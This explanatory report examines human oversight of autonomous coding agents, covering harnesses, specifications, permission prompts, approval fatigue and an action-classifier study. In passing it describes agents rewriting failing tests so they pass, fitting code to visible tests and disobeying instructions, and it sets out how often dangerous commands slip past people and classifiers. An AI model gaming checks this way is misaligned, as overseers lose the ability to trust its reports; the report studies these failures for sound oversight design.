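# Human judgement and oversight in organisations where autonomous agents do most of the work

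## What people and agents each do

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent by its tools, which let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. A person states the task but does not dictate the steps. The model picks a first action, such as opening a file. The surrounding software performs it and returns the result, which the model uses to pick its next action. This repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck.

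Some organisations now hand whole tasks to agents. Their employees decide what to build and how good it has to be, and they answer for the result, but they write little of it themselves. Software development has gone furthest. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) from customers who build on its models. In early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The share of agents that do programming is probably lower, because the sample counted actions and one programming job can take hundreds of small edits.

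### One task from request to release

In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) describes having agents add a favourites feature to a demonstration film app, and gives a short sample instruction that shows the usual stages of such a job.

The work starts with an issue, an entry in the project's shared list of things to do. A useful issue includes a specification, which states what the work must do and what limits it must respect, and acceptance criteria, which someone will use to judge whether the work is good enough. For the favourites button, the criteria might be that one tap saves a film, a second tap removes it, and the list is still there after the app restarts. Osmani's sample instruction tells the agent to implement only the stated criteria and not to touch logins, billing, the database's structure or the existing tests. The tests need protecting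 because an agent can make a failing test pass by rewriting the test.

Before it changes anything, the agent reads the code and can set out a plan covering which files it will change and where the app will store each user's favourites. A person who objects to the plan loses a few minutes, but raising the same objection a day later may mean throwing the work away.

The agent works in a branch, a separate copy of the code where mistakes affect nobody else, but its commands can also affect other files on the developer's computer or a live database. The older safeguard is the permission prompt, a request for a person to approve one action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans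 have instead started with an action classifier, which automatically allows or blocks each action. The prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A person can also interrupt without being prompted, and an agent can escalate, which means stopping and handing over a decision. Osmani's agents escalated the first issue he gave them by marking it as needing information and halting. He thought they were right to stop, but he could not work out where to put his answer.

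When the code seems to work, the agent runs the project's automatic checks and opens a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for the shared code. Osmani instructs the agent to open it as a draft that lists the checks it ran, the risks that remain and any decision a person still has to make. In code review, someone other than the author then reads the changes and accepts them, asks for corrections or rejects them. Osmani also forbids the agent to merge the changes, that is, to add them to the shared code itself. Agents do not always follow instructions, so some projects add branch protection, a setting that makes the hosting site refuse any merge without the required approval. Osmani's favourites feature took 56 minutes, with two rejections and one human decision, while a quick-finder feature that had no rejections took seven minutes.

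After a change is merged, a person or a rule decides when to release the new version, and any fault that review missed then reaches users. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, labels each of its agent runs as a success, flawed, blocked or manual, and ships only the successes. After release, people or programs watch the app for crashes and complaints. Some teams give this job to an agent too, which files a new issue when it finds something wrong. Other agents pick up the issue, and the cycle can run without a person unless someone has deliberately included one.

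The harness consists of the instructions, tools, permissions, tests and automatic checks that surround the model and shape an agent's work. Most organisations rent their models and cannot alter them, so most of their control comes through the harness. The harness matters even more in unattended operation, when agents work for long stretches, often overnight, with no person watching. Anthropic reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, has research agents work through the night and hand over finished pull requests by morning. A permission prompt overnight would hold up the work until somebody woke. People therefore intervene before the run, by setting the goal and the harness, and after it, by reviewing the work.

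### In the loop and on the loop

*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) sorts these arrangements by the person's position in the work. Morris, who works at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, describes software development as two connected loops. In the "why loop", people have an idea, try out the working software and revise the idea. The "how loop" produces the code, tests and designs needed to build that software. He assumes that people will keep the why loop, since they are the ones who want the result, and asks what they should do about the how loop.

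A person in the loop approves each step before it happens, reading every line of code or answering every permission prompt. Morris grants that this can be useful, because an agent can get stuck on a fault that an experienced programmer would understand and fix in seconds. But agents write code faster than people can inspect it, so inspection slows all the work down.

A person on the loop supervises the process and steps in when needed. Morris also gives the phrase a more demanding sense, which concerns how the person responds to faulty output. If a heart icon does not change colour when a user taps it, someone in the loop corrects the icon or tells the agent to. Someone on the loop instead changes the harness, perhaps by adding a test that taps every button and checks for a visible response, so that the agent also gets the next icon right.

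People can also stay outside the how loop altogether. They describe the software, try it, and ask for another version if it is bad, which is what "vibe coding" usually means. Morris objects that agents work more slowly and go wrong more often in a tangled codebase, and the extra time costs money even though users never see whether the code is tidy. He expects agents to take over much of the work on the harness too, with people considering each suggested improvement at first and some going through automatically later. He suspects that for routine software, the end state may look a lot like vibe coding.

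As Claude Code users gain experience, they appear to shift from approving the agent's actions beforehand to watching it work and intervening. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how users oversee the agent, which is plausible, but about nine in ten turns still ran without interruption, and the figures don't show whether users were watching during those turns.

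### From autocomplete to the dark factory

The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro has proposed a scale of AI-assisted programming that runs from a little help with typing to software whose code no person ever sees. Willison notes in *The Five Levels* that the scale has six levels, because it starts at zero.

| Level | Shapiro's name for it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, with suggested completions or snippets from a chatbot |
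| 1 | The coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews all of them |
| 2 | The junior developer | Programs together with the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | The developer | Reviews code full time, while AI generates most of it |
| 4 | The engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, as a manager would, while agents do the work |
| 5 | The dark software factory | Designs the system that turns specifications into software, and does not look at the code |

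Shapiro had seen dozens of companies try to use AI on their code, and he thought each had gone through the same stages. He modelled his scale of these stages on the levels of driving automation that the US road-safety agency drew up in 2013, as he explains in a passage quoted in another post, *The Five Levels*. No car had then passed level 2, but the scale gave people a common language for what was still to come. Shapiro's scale does the same for teams using AI, very few of which have reached its upper levels.

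The name "dark factory" comes from a plant run by the robot maker Fanuc, where the lights are off because robots do not need to see. Shapiro calls the software version "a black box that turns specs into software", and the people he knew who worked this way were in teams of fewer than five. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes one of these teams, which has three people and forbids them to write or review code. Osmani calls his own arrangement a lights-on factory, in which agents work through his queue of tasks and he reads the code where a mistake would do the most damage.

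The big step for oversight is from level 3 to level 4, where reading code stops being the person's main job. A company doesn't have to be at one level and move up as a whole, though the scale gives that impression. Osmani sets autonomy task by task, and gives an agent more once its earlier work of the same kind in the same project has passed its checks. The same programmer could reasonably work at level 2 on a payment system and at level 4 on a hobby site in one afternoon.

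### How far the change has gone

Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, as Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports from the company's annual review, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). Reviewers may change or reject these drafts, and the figure does not measure lines of code. It is a minimum because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. The published shares imply that pull requests without a detected agent also grew over those six months, from roughly 90 million a month to somewhere below 165 million. Agents that GitHub missed may explain part of that growth.

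GitHub hosts weekend projects alongside the code of large companies, so its overall average hides differences between kinds of project. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories (where projects store their code) that hold critical open-source software. Agents co-authored 10% of the pull requests there in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. This count and the GitHub-wide one use different methods, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but it would make sense for agents to spread more slowly in code that many other programs depend on.

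Surveys and company studies, by contrast, tend to support the enthusiasts. In a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents there worked six times as many hours as employees in August 2026. Anthropic builds the agents it uses, which few employers do.

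Change has been slower in more ordinary firms. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), a study of 718 firms, found that agents made people more productive at coding, but software output did not rise as much because review slowed it down. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but less hiring. The most valuable uses often came from companies that had reorganised people's roles around the AI.

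### Three meanings of oversight

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Approval could mean that an engineer read the code closely enough to find its faults, had the power to reject it, or was accountable for it. People use the word "oversight" for all three.

Noticing a fault takes attention and knowledge. For example, a reviewer, a user or an automatic test may detect that a heart icon does not respond.

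Whether people can stop or reverse a fault depends on their access and timing. A reviewer can reject a change before it is merged, and the team can usually restore the previous version after release, but nobody can recall an email that has gone to every customer. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but a whole task may contain hundreds of calls, so the risk that at least one is irreversible is higher.

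Answering for a fault means explaining it to the people it harmed, fixing it and bearing the consequences. Tests and agents can do some of the explaining and fixing, but the consequences fall on a person or a company, so Osmani wants every automated system to have someone "on the hook".

A person can easily have authority over an agent's work without understanding it well enough to check it. Osmani was running several projects at once when he merged a favourites feature that Claude had written, after the tests passed and a quick look in the browser showed nothing wrong. A couple of days later, he wanted to change what happened when a user tapped the icon and found that he could not explain how the feature worked. He owned the repository, had approved the feature and could have removed it at any time, but he could not have spotted a fault by reading the code.

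Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approving every action. But the ability to intervene is of little use to a person who cannot tell when it matters. An action classifier may catch and block a dangerous command while everyone is asleep, but if it lets one through, a person who never saw the command will have to answer for the damage.

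## Turning goals and quality standards into instructions

A programmer who writes code by hand makes hundreds of small decisions, often without noticing. Someone who gives the job to an agent has to make the important decisions in advance or accept whatever the agent chooses.

People start with a goal, the improvement they want, and write the specification and acceptance criteria to serve it. Teams keep requirements that apply to every task as standing rules in files that the agent reads before it starts. If a computer can test a requirement, the team can also add an automatic check that rejects any change that doesn't meet the requirement.

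### From a vague wish to a test

Suppose someone on a team wants a service (a program that answers requests from an app) to "start quickly". *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a project at OpenAI where engineers could make this goal precise by telling an agent to "ensure service startup completes in under 800ms" (0.8 seconds). The other details in this table are invented to show the steps around that instruction.

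| Step | The startup wish at this step |
|---|---|
| Goal | People should not have to wait for the service after a restart |
| Specification | Shorten the time from launch until the service can answer requests, without skipping security checks or removing features |
| Acceptance criterion | Out of 20 starts on the standard test machine, at least 19 take less than 800 milliseconds |
| Standing rule | New features must not load large files during startup |
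| Automatic check | Before each merge, a program starts the service 20 times, reads the times from its logs and blocks the change if more than one start is too slow |

An agent can work to the 800-millisecond limit only if it can measure how long the app takes to start. Lopopolo's team therefore gave each agent a private copy of the running app, with its own logs and timings. Without these, an agent would have to guess from the code which parts were slow.

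Each step also loses information. The person who made the wish may have been thinking of a customer with ten years of records, while the test machine holds almost none. The number leaves out the reason it was chosen. A start of 790 milliseconds passes and one of 810 fails, though no user could tell them apart, and the rule doesn't specify how much extra complexity the agent should accept to save those 20 milliseconds.

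The agent can meet the criterion and still miss the goal. If it postpones the slow loading until the first request arrives, the service will be ready in 300 milliseconds, but the first user will wait three seconds. The agent need not be trying to cheat, since programmers often postpone work for good reasons. The check would pass, though a person who remembered the original complaint would probably object. Agents can also fit their code to the tests they see, which is one reason some teams hide test scenarios from them.

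Another rule can close part of the gap. Lopopolo's other example sets a two-second limit for every timed operation in four critical user journeys, meaning sequences of steps that users often take. This would catch the slow first request if it belonged to one of the four. Somebody still has to choose those journeys, and the limit doesn't apply to any others.

### OpenAI's experiment with no hand-written code

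In late August 2025, Lopopolo's team started with an empty repository and a rule that people would write none of the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the app, the tests, the documentation and its own first instruction file, with a few existing templates to guide it. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product.

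Three engineers did this at first, and the team later grew to seven. They averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, though nobody built a handwritten version for comparison. People could review the changes but didn't have to. Codex checked its own work, asked other agents to review it, revised it until they approved it, and often merged the result itself. Based on the totals, pull requests averaged nearly 700 lines, so an engineer who read all of their own pull requests would have read more than 2,000 lines a day.

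Progress was slow at first. Lopopolo says this was because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed to work towards a large goal, not because of the model itself. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build it, rather than taking over the code or telling it to try harder. The rest of their work was setting priorities, turning users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checking the results.

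#### A map instead of a manual

The team first put its guidance into one large AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents read when they start. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the long file used up space needed for the task and the code. It also marked so many rules as important that the agents couldn't tell which ones mattered for the task. People stopped updating it, and a program couldn't easily check which parts of such a large file were still true.

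They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of designs, plans, product specifications and quality grades. The agent opens the documents its task requires. Automatic checks test whether the documents are up to date and properly linked, and a "doc-gardening" agent looks for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

The map is useful only if the knowledge is in the repository. Codex could not use a decision that the team had reached in a chat thread or that an engineer only remembered. Lopopolo compares Codex to a new employee who joins three months after the discussion. The team kept finding such decisions and adding them to the repository.

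#### Rules that the code has to pass

Documentation alone did not keep the code coherent, so the team also imposed a strict architecture. Each area of the business, such as app settings, is divided into six layers, from data definitions to the user's screen. Code may rely on other layers in only one direction, and functions that every area needs, such as login, enter through a single designated route. These rules stop agents from taking shortcuts that connect distant parts of the program.

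Linters, programs that inspect code without running it, enforce the layers. Codex wrote the linters too. Their error messages explain how to fix the fault, so an agent that breaks a rule gets that instruction when it needs it. Lopopolo notes that companies usually put off such a rigid design until they have hundreds of engineers. His team found that agents needed it early, but let the agents decide how to meet its requirements. For example, the team required Codex to check the form of incoming data but let it choose the software library.

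Many rules began as a reviewer's comment or a user's bug report. The team first updated the documentation, and if that wasn't enough, it turned the rule into code. This is working on the loop in Morris's sense. One such rule limits file size, and it applies to every later change without anyone having to ask. Lopopolo calls such rules "taste invariants", and others cover names and log formats.

#### The Friday clean-up

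Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository, including the bad ones, so poor code spread. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but could not keep up.

The team then wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared helper code instead of rewriting it each time, and never guessing what form incoming data will take. Background agents now search regularly for violations, update the quality grades and open small pull requests with repairs. A person can review most of these in under a minute. This takes much less time than a day a week, but the agents search for kinds of mess that the team has already identified. A new kind could spread until somebody noticed it and wrote another principle.

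#### What the experiment leaves open

Lopopolo says the team does not know whether the design of a system written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years. This is the most important gap in the evidence. A poor design often causes problems late, when people want a change that the original structure makes difficult, so five months is too short to find out. The team is also still learning where human judgement helps most, and it can't predict how the arrangement will change as models improve. Codex can now take some features from a single prompt to a merged change, but Lopopolo warns other teams not to expect this without a similar investment.

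Böckeler, an engineer at Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that the measures mostly protect the internal quality of the code, and says Lopopolo doesn't explain how the team checked that the product did what it should. She also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain software. Her criticism about checking the product is slightly too strong, because Lopopolo does describe agents operating the app, reproducing a bug and recording videos before and after the repair. This is decent evidence that a known bug is gone, but it doesn't show that the tests cover what users need, and Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults reached users.

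In this setting, agents could also correct mistakes quickly, so the team let changes merge with few obstacles rather than delay work by waiting for a person. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible where agents produce less. It would also be a bad policy for a payment system, however fast the agents are, because correcting the code later doesn't bring back lost money.

### How much the user's knowledge matters

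OpenAI's engineers knew a lot about software and could tell when a rule was missing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much wider range of users, with about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as the user's or Claude's. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

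The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A senior programmer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and spots the unusual month-end case it gets wrong.

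Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and found at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28–33%. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to help nearly as much as mastery. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for novices.

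The difference was larger when something went wrong. In sessions with errors, failed tests or signs of frustration, experts reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of task, estimated value, month and subject, and with users in the same broad type of job, so the gap does not simply reflect experts choosing easier work. But the ratings of expertise and success overlap, because a user who asks for tests looks more expert and the same tests can supply the evidence for a verified success. The gap is narrower on a looser measure that doesn't require this evidence, where 77% of novice sessions succeeded at least partly, compared with 91–92% for intermediate users and above. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used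 the code afterwards.

A background in programming made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Managers did slightly better than the software workers, perhaps because they are good at delegating or because they are more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied. These results make sense if much of the skill is in stating what a good result is. The accountant knows which sums have to match, and a programmer who doesn't could write tidy code that enforces the wrong rule.

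Anthropic says that people decide what to build and agents decide how, but by its own figures the agent makes about three in ten planning decisions, and it may influence many of the rest. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They faced five decisions, each with two reasonable options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour and did not tell the analysts. The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had no influence.

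*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports that about half of the analysts surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own ideas than the AI's. Because both options were reasonable, the trial does not show that experts accept bad advice. But choosing what to measure means choosing an acceptance criterion, and the same advisory programme might look good by one measure and poor by the other. A team that lets an agent draft its criteria could approve a standard it would never have written itself, and later remember that standard as its own idea.

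### Who sets the standards in other companies

Anthropic's 66 interviews at 58 companies cover law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and technology firms. The researchers chose the companies for their variety (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*), so the interviews can show how firms set standards for AI, but not how common each approach is.

Companies that wanted AI to do an expert's work often needed that expert to write the prompts, design the process and judge the output, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews. At one company, for example, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions, which someone who didn't know the business could have missed.

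A company can have excellent standards that nobody writes down because the experts who know them expect to lose by helping. One employee compared giving such help to building their own coffin. An assistant at a law firm had used AI to draft better letters than his colleagues'. When two partners called him in to ask how he wrote his prompts, he did not want to share his method because he regarded it as a trade secret.

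Managers and experts can also disagree about what the standard is. One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents and hoped to double each reviewer's output. Some reviewers began to finish a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to speed up the slower ones. The slower reviewers may have been reluctant to take on twice the work, or they may have been checking things that the others skipped. Managers couldn't tell which from the times alone. If the company wrote "two minutes per document" into its process, it would be deciding how carefully reviewers should check documents without having discussed the question.

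People still decided what was worth doing. A chief technology officer called Claude a terrible product manager, because deciding which features matter depends heavily on taste. Faisal reports that some companies moved staff towards code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions, where work now piled up. One law firm no longer needs junior lawyers to write certain first drafts, so junior and senior lawyers review the AI's drafts together. The juniors learn from the senior lawyers what a good document looks like, which suggests that the firm can't put the whole standard into a prompt.

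### Whether a team can write its judgement down once

Lopopolo writes of the clean-up rules that "human taste is captured once, then enforced continuously on every line of code". This is about right for a limit on file size, because the rule applies equally to every agent and nobody has to remember it or insist on it. In a later article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler agrees that automatic checks reliably catch structural problems, such as duplicated code, missing tests and breaches of style.

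She finds that ordinary checks and reviews by another model are much weaker at catching some of the mistakes that matter most, such as when an agent misdiagnoses a fault, adds features nobody needs or misunderstands its instructions. Neither catches these mistakes reliably enough to justify less supervision. If the person never made clear what they wanted, no check can establish that the result is correct.

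People often can't state their goals and standards clearly because part of what they know is tacit. They can use this knowledge but have never put it into words, and perhaps couldn't. Böckeler's examples include knowing which conventions a codebase depends on and which are only habits, and knowing which untidy code the company tolerates for business reasons. An experienced programmer may feel disgust at a 300-line function before thinking of any rule against it.

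One manufacturer in Anthropic's interviews had a product whose screens AI could easily translate into ten languages. The translations could have passed any accuracy test, but the company dropped the feature because it had no staff who could support customers in those languages. A rule to prevent this is easy to write once someone has noticed the problem, but few people would have thought of it beforehand. Many of OpenAI's rules also came about after a reviewer or user objected to something.

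New employees arguably face the same difficulty with written rules, and they pick up much of what they need from examples. Agents also learn from examples, and Codex copied the patterns around it without anyone describing them. But it copied good and bad patterns alike, and the engineers had to decide which ones to keep. Böckeler adds that people who write code by hand work slowly and in small steps, which gives their experience time to come to mind. When agents merge changes that no person has read, people have fewer chances to feel that something is wrong and turn that feeling into a rule.

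Goals change as well. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison in July 2026 that two years earlier, a product manager might have spent six months agreeing on requirements and writing a thorough specification before anyone wrote code. She said that getting from idea to product used to take six to twelve months and now took perhaps a week, so engineers need a better sense of what is worth building. Teams that build this quickly can also change their goals quickly, and each change may leave outdated rules in place.

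The startup rule could easily remain in force after it stops being useful. If the team later kept a spare copy of the service running at all times, so that users never waited for a restart, the 800-millisecond check would still block changes, and agents would still spend time and money satisfying it. Böckeler raises a related problem with checks that never fail. The code may be excellent, or the check may be unable to detect what is wrong with it. Rules can also contradict each other as they accumulate, and she doesn't know how far to trust agents to choose sensibly between them. She treats the harness as something people have to keep maintaining.

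OpenAI's team maintains its rules partly with agents. The doc-gardening agent compares the documents with the code, so it can find rules that the code no longer follows. It is much less likely to find a rule that the code still follows but the company no longer needs, unless somebody has recorded why the rule was there.

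## Approving actions one at a time

A team can write rules only for problems it foresees. An agent told to speed up a service's startup might delete a folder of old records, and the check that startup takes under 800 milliseconds would still pass. Permission prompts cover such cases by requiring a person to approve each action before it takes effect.

Before running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the agent pauses and shows it to the developer, who can approve it, reject it, or tell the program not to ask again about similar commands. The prompt shows only the text of the command, so the developer has to work out what it will do, which files or systems it will affect, and whether the task calls for it. For example, deleting a folder called "build" is harmless if the computer can generate its contents again, but it could destroy important work if someone has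 stored the only copy there.

Most commands are routine, and an agent may run the same tests thirty times in an afternoon. According to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Approval fatigue sets in when they keep clicking "approve" but stop reading. Hospitals have struggled with the same problem, called alert fatigue, since the early 2000s.

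### Doctors and drug warnings

Prescribing software checks each new order against the patient's other medicines and warns the doctor if two of them interact. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Doctors override an estimated 79.8% of these warnings, according to a review of 44 studies, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). The rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

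Many of those overrides are right. The patient may have taken both drugs together for years, or the doctor may already plan to watch for the side effect. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) gathers 23 studies of various drug warnings, in which expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who dismissed warnings most often. Even in this group, 68.2% were appropriate. Of the other 158, about a fifth put the patient at risk of serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can kill, and more than a quarter risked a sharp fall in blood pressure.

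A high override rate can therefore result from good judgement or from no judgement at all. Somebody has to go back through the individual cases to find out which.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, investigated why clinicians stop responding to alerts. They studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 drug warnings. One possible cause was overload, in which too many messages compete for attention. Another was desensitisation, in which clinicians pay less attention to a message the more often they see it.

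The results favoured overload over desensitisation. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept each reminder for every extra one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient. But six newly introduced reminders did not become less effective over time. Desensitisation may depend on the kind of message, though, because Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both causes are a concern for permission prompts, which are numerous and repetitive.

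### Looking for something rare

A drug warning at least signals a possible problem, but permission prompts look much the same for harmless and dangerous commands, so the developer has to spot the dangerous ones.

In 1943, Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). A phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or prevent the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

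A permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it, whereas Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment. This makes the developer's job more like reading X-rays. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where experts can look at an image for as long as they like. But people still miss rare things even when they have time to look.

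Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described this rare-target effect in 2005. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, the share of targets people missed rose from about 10% to 30–40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. Expertise doesn't remove the effect. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common.

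Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women, and dangerous commands may well be rarer than that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

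The effect occurs mainly because people change how much evidence they want before they say they have found something. They can still tell a target from a harmless object about as well as before. Feedback had helped Mackworth's observers, but in several experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, the effect appeared or grew when people learned after each answer whether it was right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Developers get much the same feedback, because nearly every command they approve turns out fine.

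Some of these misses come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their own mistakes if they could change their answers. An approved command runs at once, so the developer may not get that chance. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. That remedy mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. A company could imitate it by planting fake dangerous commands among the real prompts, but developers would then have even more prompts to answer.

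### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from its March figure of 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

So users are 13 times as likely to reject a plan as a command, which shows that they are willing to say no. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because a developer may send back a safe plan just to change a detail, and there is seldom much to change about a command that runs the tests. Even so, people can judge a plan by what they want, which they know well, but to judge a command they have to predict what a line of code will do to a computer.

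Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they received. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off, so the realistic alternative to an action classifier in those sessions was no checks.

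### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 people

An approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands people let through. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour, and they worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the tester's answer was recorded. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

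Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The action classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers' answers as a second check on the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. However, a person who saw only the few commands the classifier allowed might have read those prompts more carefully.

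Testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, on a much shorter timescale than the months that Ancker and colleagues studied. But even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would not have prevented most of the failures.

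Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when customers let agents run longer. It commissioned the study and published the results in the article announcing the classifier as the new default. Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

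The testers were not working on their own systems either, so they had no data to lose, and some may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer who recognises the name of the company's live database has a better reason to stop. But people usually take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them, and developers at work have deadlines. Developers' true refusal rate could be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times that figure to match the classifier's.

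#### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also has some weaker evidence from real work. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

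These percentages cover only sessions that the safety system had flagged as suspicious, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. They may also mislead about which mode is safer. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions and 10 serious accidents each, but the system flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 classifier sessions, perhaps because people gave unattended agents more ambitious tasks. The shares would be about 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the system flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and the more careful ones may have preferred the classifier. The tester study deserves more weight because it avoids these problems by putting the same commands to both.

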